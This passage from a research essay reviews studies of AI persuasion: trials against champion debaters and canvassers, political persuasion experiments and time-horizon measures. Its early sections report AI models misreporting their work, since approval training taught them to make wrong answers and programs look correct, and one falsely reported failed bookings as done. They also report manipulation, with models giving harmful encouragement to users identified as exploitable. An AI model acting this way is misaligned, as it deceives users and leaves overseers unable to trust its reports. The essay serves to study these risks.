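| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models hardly became more correct. Readers misjudged 58.5% of answers from the model trained with the task-specific reward model, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

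The models had learned several ways to look right. On the reading task, they invented more believable evidence, quoted selectively and stopped contradicting themselves halfway through an argument. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read, which forced people to rely on tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the human checker wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set.

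The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed grade, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

Even after training, readers caught 30 to 35% of the wrong answers, well above the 20% threshold in the invented example. The models probably replaced clumsy wrong answers with convincing wrong ones, which would also explain why their overall accuracy changed so little.

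The models were small, and stronger ones would answer correctly more often. The readers also had little time and no reason to have an opinion about the passage beforehand. Making an answer look right to such readers is a form of persuasion, but it may require different skills from changing a belief someone already holds.

### Users' approval and engagement

Manipulation is persuasion that works by deception or by bypassing people's judgement. Training on users' reactions could make a model more manipulative than training on paid raters' reactions, because users may have told the model a great deal about themselves, which raters usually haven't.

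Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, took a model that already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other AI models. The users asked for emotional support, help with bookings, advice about risky choices and opinions on politics. Within a few rounds, the model began to encourage harmful behaviour when users rewarded it for doing so.

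In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see that it had. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another AI to filter such conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying but learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

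The most worrying result came from the conversations about emotional support, where the researchers made only 2% of users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the change. Adding safety examples had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

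Since the users were simulated, the experiment shows what such training can produce, not how often it would happen with customers. Williams and colleagues admit that some of the set-ups were unrealistic. A model that learns to manipulate a poor simulator may also learn tricks that don't work on people. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) scored simulators on how closely their changes of belief resembled people's. AI models that were only told to play the target of persuasion scored 64, against a human reference of 80, while a simulator designed to revise its beliefs by the rules of probability scored 81.

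In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several changes that may have contributed to this behavior, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who noted that the company had never added a reward of this kind before and considered it risky.

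Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead. Strong approval from users had helped to get a worse model released. The episode doesn't show that the update was better at changing minds, because nobody reported measuring that. The sycophancy also became obvious within days, and a superhuman manipulator would probably be harder to notice.

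Engagement is different from approval. The LessWrong post suggests that models may be rewarded for longer conversations. OpenAI's account doesn't describe such a reward, but the company does look at usage patterns when it tests a new version on a few users. Engagement could therefore influence which model the company releases, even if it isn't part of the reward. This pressure would be weak compared with that from millions of graded attempts, because a company chooses among only a few versions.

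*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes a month-long trial in which 3,500 people talked to models with varying degrees of relationship-seeking behavior. Participants increasingly sought the AI's company even as they liked it less, and they became most attached to moderately relationship-seeking models. Emotional conversations improved their mood at the time but brought no lasting social or psychological benefit. Attachment might make a person easier to persuade, but the trial, as Gausen describes it, did not measure changes of opinion.

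### Training models to persuade

When developers reward persuasion directly, models improve at it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages per product, candidate or news story, and an AI playing 20 people chose between them. The model then learned to imitate the winning message. In another version, it also learned to predict what the simulated audience thought of both messages.

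In the version with audience comments, simulated people preferred the sales pitch from the trained version of Llama, one of the models, to the untrained version's in about 56% of comparisons. Real people chose the trained model's pitch at almost the same rate, in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This is one of the few results showing that persuasion training on simulated people carries over to real ones, but the improvement is modest and comes from a single task.

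Deception increased too. The share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a relative increase of 14%. In social media posts by the other model, Qwen, disinformation nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%. Harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Only disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell. Most of the starting rates were low, so the large relative increases reported in the study make the changes sound bigger than they were.

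The most direct test of training for persuasion is much larger. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities had about 77,000 British adults discuss politics with 19 AI models.

Each participant rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, talked with a model that tried to move them towards it, and then rated their agreement again. The 707 positions were balanced between left and right, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final rating between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

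The researchers tried to increase persuasion in several ways.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | +1.59 | Higher, if later training stays the same |
| Imitating about 9,000 persuasive conversations, in open models | +0.26, too small to distinguish from chance | 4.9 points more claims accurate |
| Choosing each reply with a persuasion reward model, in open models | +2.32 | 2.2 points fewer claims accurate |
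| The same method, in models from leading companies | +0.63 | – |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | 12.5 points fewer claims accurate |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | 10 to 16 points fewer claims accurate in the most persuasive models |
| Giving the model information about the person | +0.43 | – |

The researchers trained the reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the language model generated at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted effect. For a small open model, this raised the effect from about 6 points to about 9, in line with the maximum 51% gain the researchers report for post-training (any training after pretraining). That made the small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

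Choosing the best of 12 replies is a mild form of optimisation, because it doesn't change the language model's weights. Reinforcement learning with the same reward model could optimise much more strongly and produce replies that the original model would almost never write. It would also exploit the reward model's mistakes more. The results therefore don't show how persuasive a determined developer could make a model.

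The gain was much smaller in models from leading companies, and one of the two experiments that tested them found no gain. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, so the reward model has less to choose from. The models may also have been closer to a limit on how much a short conversation can change people's views. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

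Prompting also mattered. Telling the model simply to be as persuasive as possible produced an average effect of 8.34 points, while telling it to focus on facts and evidence produced 10.60, or 27% more. Methods from the psychology of persuasion did less well. Appealing to the listener's moral values, for example, worked worse than the simple instruction.

The number of checkable claims in a conversation best predicted how persuasive it was, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Of the 466,769 claims the researchers checked, 81% were mostly accurate, but accuracy fell as models became more persuasive. When told to concentrate on facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

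When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not persuade significantly better, so we cannot conclude that false claims persuade better than true ones. A simpler explanation, from AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, is that a model that tries to make many claims may run out of reliable ones. Knowledge and speed may therefore explain much of AI's persuasive ability, and ordinary pretraining improves a model's knowledge without any reward for persuasion.

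Combining the most effective methods gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Nearly 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate.

The two versions of GPT-4o are about the same size, so OpenAI's later training probably accounts for most of the 3.5-point difference in persuasiveness between them. That is more than the 3.19 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Ordinary product training can evidently make a model much more persuasive. The reward based on thumbs-up ratings can't be the cause, because OpenAI introduced it in the April update, after the March version. The cause might be training on raters' approval, or training that made the model more fluent or more willing to cite facts.

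Persuasion has still had little training of this kind compared with mathematics. The conversations used to build the reward model took people about 8,400 hours, if each lasted the usual nine minutes. A program can almost instantly check as many mathematical answers as there were conversations.

### Does flattery change anyone's mind?

Sycophancy and persuasion can require opposite responses. If a user who supports rent control asks a model about it, the easiest way for the model to win approval is to agree, which leaves the user's opinion unchanged or strengthens it. Arguing against rent control might change the user's mind but risks a poor rating. In the political conversations Williams and colleagues studied, training led the model to agree with even extreme views.

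The conflict disappears when the user has no firm opinion. A person who doesn't know whether a program works will approve of it only if something convinces them that it does. Wen and colleagues studied this kind of case and found that approval training made their models more convincing. In the conversations about risky choices, users were undecided, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more of them took the risk. Approval training should therefore teach a model to make its own work look good and to persuade undecided people, but it gives much less practice at persuading opponents.

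Altman's prediction and the LessWrong post do not make this distinction. Political persuasion, sales and negotiation usually require moving someone towards a position the persuader has chosen, and only training that deliberately targets this skill rewards it consistently.

Developers also train against flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training and the model's standing instructions, and it later added tests for sycophancy to its release process. According to Wang and colleagues, changing a model's instructions or internal activity can increase or reduce sycophancy, so training on human feedback doesn't make it inevitable.

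However, reducing sycophancy might do little to make models less persuasive, and could even make them more so, since a model has to disagree with people to change their minds. Developers could instead train models to refuse requests for harmful persuasion, but this protection has been incomplete. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* tests whether models will attempt such persuasion. According to the project's account, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced emotional and coercive arguments for joining the terrorist group ISIS when told to persuade a user to join. Refusal training also affects a model's willingness to persuade more than its ability, so the model may still be highly persuasive if someone removes its safeguards.

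### The slow feedback on lasting influence

It is easy to measure whether someone's opinion has changed at the end of a conversation, but a persuader usually wants the change to last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42% of the immediate effect remained. That is substantial for a nine-minute conversation, but most of the change that would have counted toward a grade given right afterward was gone within a month.

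A developer who wanted to train for lasting influence would have to wait for the results. If each result took a month, the developer could complete at most 12 rounds of training a year that each built on the last. But it could run many conversations at once and train a reward model to predict from a transcript what someone would believe a month later. Barnes argued similarly in 2021 that even if the reward depends on opinions several days later, learning to persuade is much easier than learning to act in the world for years.

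The delay matters more for the most ambitious kinds of persuasion, such as winning a person's trust over a year or building a political movement. Each attempt takes a long time, involves many other influences and can't be repeated from the same starting point. Williams and colleagues found that training became unstable even with conversations of up to ten steps. In Wei's terms, an immediate change of opinion, unlike lasting influence, is fairly verifiable, so AI should master persuasion in short conversations first.

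### Evolved resistance and the ceiling on persuasion

Persuasion has probably affected people's survival and reproduction for as long as they have had language, since it helped to be able to win allies and not to be easily talked into things by strangers. Evolution may therefore have made people good at both persuading and resisting persuasion. Barnes partly accepted this argument. She did not expect a short conversation with an untrusted party to easily change people's important actions.

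If evolution made people skilled persuaders, the human baseline is high and AI should take longer to reach it, as Moravec expected for social skills in general. Erdil's version of the theory is less clear about persuasion, because he thinks selection for communication was weak until human culture took off. People's resistance to persuasion, on the other hand, makes persuading them harder for humans and AI alike, so it delays AI relative to humans only if people resist AI more than they resist other people.

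Training on human approval might make persuasion an early superhuman skill in some cases. But when ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics in three rounds of conversation, it was less persuasive if they had reason to think it was politically biased (*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*). People distrust biased humans too, but millions of users talk to the same few AI models, so a reputation for bias could make a model less persuasive to all of them at once.

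AI may also get around some defences against persuasion. People often take a long, careful reply as a sign that someone has made an effort for them, but a model can write one for anybody in seconds. Resistance to strangers may also offer little protection against a companion. Barnes noted that friends and partners probably influence people far more than short messages do, and that human persuaders can't spend hours with every target. An AI can, and Gausen's results suggest that some people would give it that time even when they no longer enjoyed it much.

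Finally, persuasion may have a low ceiling. Nobody can play noughts and crosses at a superhuman level, because an ordinary adult can already play it perfectly. Persuasion is harder, but its outcome depends heavily on the listener's interests, loyalties and circumstances, which a speaker can't control. Famous politicians may owe much of their success to arriving at the right moment. If so, the gap between a good persuader and the best possible one is smaller than it is in chess or mathematics.

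Some experiments fit this view. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither tailoring messages to people nor letting them interact with the AI was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues also found little benefit from tailoring, but in their far larger study, conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message, so generic messages had not reached the ceiling. They still expect limits, partly because there may be psychological bounds on how far people can change their minds. They also doubt that many people outside a paid study would choose to have long, demanding political conversations with an AI.

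If persuasion has a low ceiling, the best human persuaders can't be far ahead of everyone else, which would make them easier for AI to match. But AI would also have little room to surpass them, so it could reach their level early without ever becoming much better.

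## Has AI overtaken skilled human persuaders?

By 2026, AI had overtaken skilled human persuaders in at least one setting, typed conversations of about 15 minutes with strangers. Most of the evidence comes from one large set of experiments. AI changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did and raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers. Its lead over the debaters seems to come mainly from how much it can write in the time.

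### Earlier contests

Earlier contests were closer. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Anthropic had people and AI models write arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims on unfamiliar issues, such as whether to regulate AI companions. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading one argument. The human arguments moved readers slightly more than those of Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model at the time, but the difference could have been due to chance. The human writers were not experts in persuasion, though the best could win a bonus.

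In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers to ten two-option questions. A persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chatted with them and argued for an assigned answer, which was sometimes wrong. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose that answer.

Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader was assigned to argue for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a person. Claude's lead was 10 points when the assigned answer was wrong, but only 3.5 points when it was right, since most people then chose it anyway. The human persuaders were ordinary online workers who were motivated to persuade but were amateurs at it.

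*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was more persuasive than humans by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Results varied widely between studies. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by 2025, and seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation.

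AI also matched some trained debaters. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) entered Meta's 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B in 100 written debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Five raters judged each debate without knowing who the debaters were. The model won 51.2% of its debates and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. Raters scored it higher than the humans for clarity and confidence, but about the same for evidence and convincingness.

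### Champions, canvassers and tournament winners

The strongest test so far is *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, released in June 2026 and revised in November. The researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

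The first three experiments measured opinions on ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. As in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, participants rated their agreement before and after a typed conversation with a persuader. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. The researchers again measured persuasion against a control group, which this time chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic.

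The AI persuaders were six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and they had much less help than the human persuaders. The researchers told the models to rely on facts, the instruction that had worked best in the 2025 study.

| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
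| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, about £8 more per conversation, and prizes of £250 to £1,000 | 4 days' notice; 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 more per conversation, and the same prizes | 21 days' notice; 8 hours of paid research; 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | £30 an hour, about £10 more per conversation, and the same prizes | About 16 hours of paid preparation in all; 7 hours of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |
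| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour and the same prizes | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 online workers who had competed over four rounds to change strangers' minds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They also chose the ten policies by voting for the positions they expected to argue best. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and half had held about 10,000 or more such conversations.

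Expertise made surprisingly little difference among the human persuaders. Tournament winners were 2.5 points more persuasive than random laypeople. Debaters, who had years of training and could choose their topics, were only about one point better than the tournament winners, and canvassers were no better than them. This fits the idea that the best human persuaders are not much better than other capable people, at least in a short typed conversation.

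AI went well beyond that range, so its lead is hard to reconcile with a ceiling just above the best people. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately in the first two experiments. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for AI. However, the debaters averaged only about 18 conversations each before coaching, too few to measure one person precisely, and the method pulls individual estimates towards the group's average. Without that adjustment, three estimates were statistically significantly above AI's, but chance would produce about 16 such results if every persuader were exactly as good as the AI.

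AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who were more opposed to the policy at the start, at 8.7 points for those a quarter of the way up the range of starting opinions and 3.7 points for those three-quarters of the way up. Training on human approval does little to reward changing the minds of people who disagree, yet this is where AI's lead was largest.

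### What happened when AI had to slow down

For the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap from both sides. They invited the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. Debaters could use it to talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how much each of their own earlier conversations had changed the other person's opinion. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

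Coached debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by about 1 point, which could be due to chance. AI's lead over the debaters, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. About half of that drop seems to come from the AI doing slightly worse in the second experiment.

The researchers also tested a version of the AI limited to roughly the debaters' speed and length. In the first experiment, debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI began in under a second and averaged 294 words. Over seven replies each, that comes to about 2,060 words from the AI and 380 from the debater. The limited AI waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 51 words.

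Models don't follow instructions about length exactly, so the researchers reset the target every day:

next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

E is the intended average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the data already collected. Suppose a model has averaged 60 words halfway through, and the intended average is 51. Its next target is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words, which would bring the final average to 51.

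| | Debaters | Coached debaters | Limited AI | Unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per reply | 54 | About 61 | About 51 | 294 |
| Checkable claims per conversation | About 3 | About 4.6 | About 12 | About 37 |
| Persuasion compared with coached debaters, in points | −1.0 | – | 0.0 | +4.1 |

When researchers limited the AI to human length and pace, its advantage disappeared. The margin of error runs from 1.7 points behind the coached debaters to 1.6 ahead, so a small difference in either direction is still possible. The researchers limited length and pace together, so the test can't separate their effects.

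Hackenburg and colleagues think the limit worked by reducing the amount of information. Participants' ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by about half as much. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

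But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Unlimited AI made three times as many claims as limited AI and was 4.2 points more persuasive. Limited AI made about 2.6 times as many claims as the coached debaters (whose count is calculated from the reported rise after coaching) but was no more persuasive. The debaters' claims were evidently more persuasive on average, perhaps because they chose better ones or responded more closely to what the other person had written.

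The researchers' own statistics weakly support this. When they compared conversations with equal numbers of claims and included the limited AI, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI, though the difference could be due to chance. Trained rhetoric may therefore still help, but in this setting it helped less than being able to write five times as much.

The chat program may have made that ability more useful than it usually is. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. Outside the experiment, a campaigner could paste in answers prepared in advance. The coached debaters had plenty of time to prepare such answers, so letting them paste might have been enough to narrow the gap.

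### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and, after a typed conversation, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and could win the same prizes as the other experts. The AI persuader was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve.

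In the June results, participants who talked to the AI gave an average of 17.2 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more. The researchers describe the AI as nearly three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 13 pence. The 10.8 pence difference between the AI and the canvassers is more certain, with a margin of error from 6.4 to 15.1 pence.

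The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with AI than with the canvassers, and AI's donors gave about 13 pence more on average. But these sums are very small, and participants were giving away part of a bonus they had just received. The firm's earlier donors gave the charity an average of about £36 each from their own money.

The evidence doesn't support explaining this result by speed as well. The researchers did not test a slower AI in the donation experiment, and a related study suggests that people's reasons for acting differ from their reasons for changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask almost 15,000 British adults to support causes such as nuclear disarmament, for instance by signing a real petition with their name and email address.

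In the second of that study's two experiments, talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points on average. The researchers compared eight strategies and found that how well a strategy changed opinions did not predict how well it got signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get signatures, adding 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies added 23.7 points.

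Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. Persuading a sympathetic person to act may depend on making the next step seem easy and getting a commitment. In the donation experiment, participants rated AI above the canvassers on both, and on all seven influences the researchers asked about, although its instructions covered only one. AI's advantage in fundraising may therefore be broader than fast recall of facts, but settling this would require comparing a slowed-down AI with canvassers at raising money.

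### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the participants back. Those in the first two experiments had typically had their conversations ten months earlier, and those in the other two about five months earlier. The effects on opinion had shrunk substantially for both human and AI persuaders. Participants from the donation experiment received another £1, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the conversations on how much they gave.

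This fits the earlier finding by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) that a little over a third of an AI's effect on political opinions remained after one month. A single conversation seems to have a modest lasting effect, whether with a human or an AI. Nobody has shown what happens when the same AI returns to a subject week after week. Repetition might sustain the effect or make people wary.

In the quiz experiments of Liu and colleagues, Claude's influence weakened from question to question, while human persuaders' influence did not. The researchers suggest that quiz takers complied less once they had seen that the AI was unreliable. The experiments required persuaders to argue for wrong answers at random, which few have to do outside a laboratory, so a more honest AI might keep its influence for longer.

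### Where the result may not apply

All these conversations were in text, which favours a persuader that writes quickly. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, over four times the debaters' rate in the chat, and an AI that talked much faster than that would be hard to follow. On the phone, AI would therefore lose much of its advantage in the number of words it can use. The tie between debaters and the slowed-down AI may be a better guide to spoken persuasion than AI's four-point lead, although the experiments did not test vocal tone, timing or charisma.

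The best evidence on voice comes from *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which studied a Chinese lender that used both people and AI to telephone borrowers who had missed a payment. A month after the due date, AI callers had collected less than human callers, by 9% of the overdue balance. On the first day of contact, the share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with AI callers, and those who did promise an AI were less likely to keep their word. The AI dates from around 2021, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

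People may feel less bound by a promise to a machine than by one to a person, and better technology may not change that. Most participants in the 2026 experiments had no particular reason to think about this, because nobody told them which persuaders were AI. Evidence conflicts on whether disclosure makes AI less persuasive. Choi and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which AI callers sold loan renewals as well as proficient people did, but saying at the start of the call that they were AI cut their success by 80%. Hackenburg and colleagues cite newer research in which labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

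The participants also gave persuaders more attention than people usually would. They earned about £12 an hour, and the researchers excluded people who did not engage. The psychologist Tom Stafford, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, doubts that most people sincerely engage with opposing views for 14 minutes in daily life. This difference in attention matters more for how much AI changes opinion in society than for how AI compares with human persuaders, since a human canvasser also has to get someone to listen.

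The human experts were strangers to the people they talked to. Much influence comes from friends, relatives, doctors and colleagues who have spent years earning trust, and the researchers accept that AI may not have an advantage over them. The researchers also didn't test negotiation, which requires finding out what the other side wants, making concessions and sometimes walking away. The persuaders they tested only had to argue for a fixed position. In November the researchers limited their conclusion to text-based conversation and the experts they had tested.

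On Linch's scale, AI has passed professional persuaders at a text version of their job and some of the world's best debaters at a task close to their speciality. It is still unclear how AI compares with a Kissinger or a Zhou Enlai, whose work consisted of long relationships and high-stakes bargaining.

### Did training pressure produce the lead?

These results only partly support the theory that training on human approval makes AI persuasive. If the theory is right, this training should make a model more persuasive with a given number of words. But AI's lead over the debaters disappeared when both used about the same number of words. The lead came from the speed at which computers produce text, which didn't have to be learned through rewards, combined with a store of facts that comes largely from pretraining.

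A general-purpose model with about a page of instructions tied with people who had chosen their topics, prepared for 16 hours and studied their opponent. In Anthropic's test two years earlier, at equal length, the best model had only matched amateurs. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but AI seems to have become considerably more persuasive per word in that time, which speed can't explain. Possible causes include approval training, better reasoning and wider knowledge.

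Speed and training pressure may also combine to make models persuasive. Speed helps a model persuade only if the model tends to write long, factual replies, and developers shape that tendency after pretraining. For example, the later version of GPT-4o in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study may have been more persuasive than the earlier one because OpenAI's training led it to put more claims into each reply.

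A direct test would make two versions of one pretrained model and train only one of them on human approval. Both would argue with members of the public in replies of about 50 words, using the same instructions and the same facts. If the approval-trained version changed more minds, the result would support the theory, because speed and knowledge could not explain the difference. The 2026 experiments compared finished commercial models, which differ in all these respects.

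## Can a skill become superhuman without being trained directly?

AI out-argued champion debaters largely because it wrote quickly and knew many facts, and neither ability came from training in persuasion. Other skills may become superhuman in the same way. According to the main rival to the pressure theory, training raises a model's general ability, and most skills improve with it, including some that no developer targeted. This view relies on transfer, in which training on one skill improves another.

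| | If training pressure decides | If general ability decides |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from one model to the next | Large where training was heavy, small elsewhere | Similar in most fields |
| Order in which AI surpasses people | Follows the amount and quality of training | Follows how hard each task is for a model, and how good people are at it |
| A skill nobody trains | Stays behind | Improves anyway |
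| A model unusually good at mathematics | May be poor at law | Is probably good at law too |

Explaining the order by general ability requires a measure of task difficulty that doesn't depend on how AI performed. If a task counts as hard because AI mastered it late, the explanation fits any order. Researchers have mostly measured difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do a task, which they can estimate without looking at model results.

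### A broad rise in written work

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) compares two pictures of AI progress. In the crashing-wave picture, a model nearly always succeeds at tasks below a certain length and nearly always fails at longer ones, so each new model suddenly becomes able to do another range of tasks. In the rising-tide picture, success falls only gently as tasks get longer, and each new model does somewhat better at all of them.

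The researchers started from 18,786 work tasks listed by the US Department of Labor. GPT-4 picked out the 11,768 in which a language model might save at least a tenth of the worker's time. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of each task, with all the information needed to do the work, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered in up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated five answers to an example on a scale from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A 7 meant a manager could use the answer without edits. The results cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

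Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, and 27% scored 9, which meant better than an average worker's. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from roughly 60% to above 70% in five quarters, between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. The fitted equation for leading models is

log-odds of success = 0.438 + 0.411 × Y − 0.308 × log₁₀(M),

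where Y is the number of years from January 2023 to the model's release and M is the task's length in minutes. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For a 90-minute task, a model from May 2024 gets about 0.40, or 60%, and one from August 2025 gets about 0.91, or 71%. For a 15-hour task, the same two models get 52% and 65%. The longer task is harder, but it gained just as much.

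Mertens and colleagues found that the slope of success against task length was four times as steep for METR's software tasks as for their own tasks. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length, it would succeed on tasks ten times as long 43% of the time under their slope and 25% under METR's. They think the kind of task explains most of the difference. METR's tasks involve things like finding a subtle bug, while much office work has many acceptable answers.

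The gentle slope also makes the growth in task length look misleadingly dramatic. The length of task that leading models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, but success at any given length rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Because length affects success so little, a small improvement lets models complete much longer tasks at the same success rate. The researchers prefer to measure the speed of progress by success rates.

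A gentle slope concerns length, but the rival theories disagree about fields, so a comparison of older and newer models on the same tasks is more useful here. The newer models improved by a similar amount in most of the 22 families of occupations. If training had only a narrow effect, computing should have improved more than the rest, because laboratories were buying training tasks mainly for mathematics and programming at the time.

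Computing did not have the highest success rate either. Models succeeded at 55.6% of computing and mathematical tasks, compared with 69.0% of installation, maintenance and repair tasks and 49.8% of legal tasks. The computing tasks took people about four times as long as the repair tasks on average, but at the overall slope, that difference in length accounts for only about 4 of the 13 points between their success rates. The repair tasks covered only the parts of the job that a language model can do in writing, and workers in different trades may have had different standards, so these percentages can't rank AI's skills against people's.

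The broad rise in ratings could also have happened without any transfer, if models simply became better at looking right. Workers judged the answers by reading them, and training on human approval rewards answers that read well in every field. The study also left out tools, files and repeated attempts, so it didn't cover programming with a set of tests to run, where training on checkable rewards should have its largest effect.

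### METR's time horizon in different fields

A model's time horizon depends on how long skilled people take to complete each task. METR uses the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts, so one hour and four hours would average to two hours. It gives the model six attempts at each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time.

Nearly all the tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined whether other fields followed the same trend by reanalysing published scores on nine benchmarks with known or estimated human completion times.

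| Field | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, competition mathematics, programming | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's system) | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | None, because a video's length hardly affects success | – |

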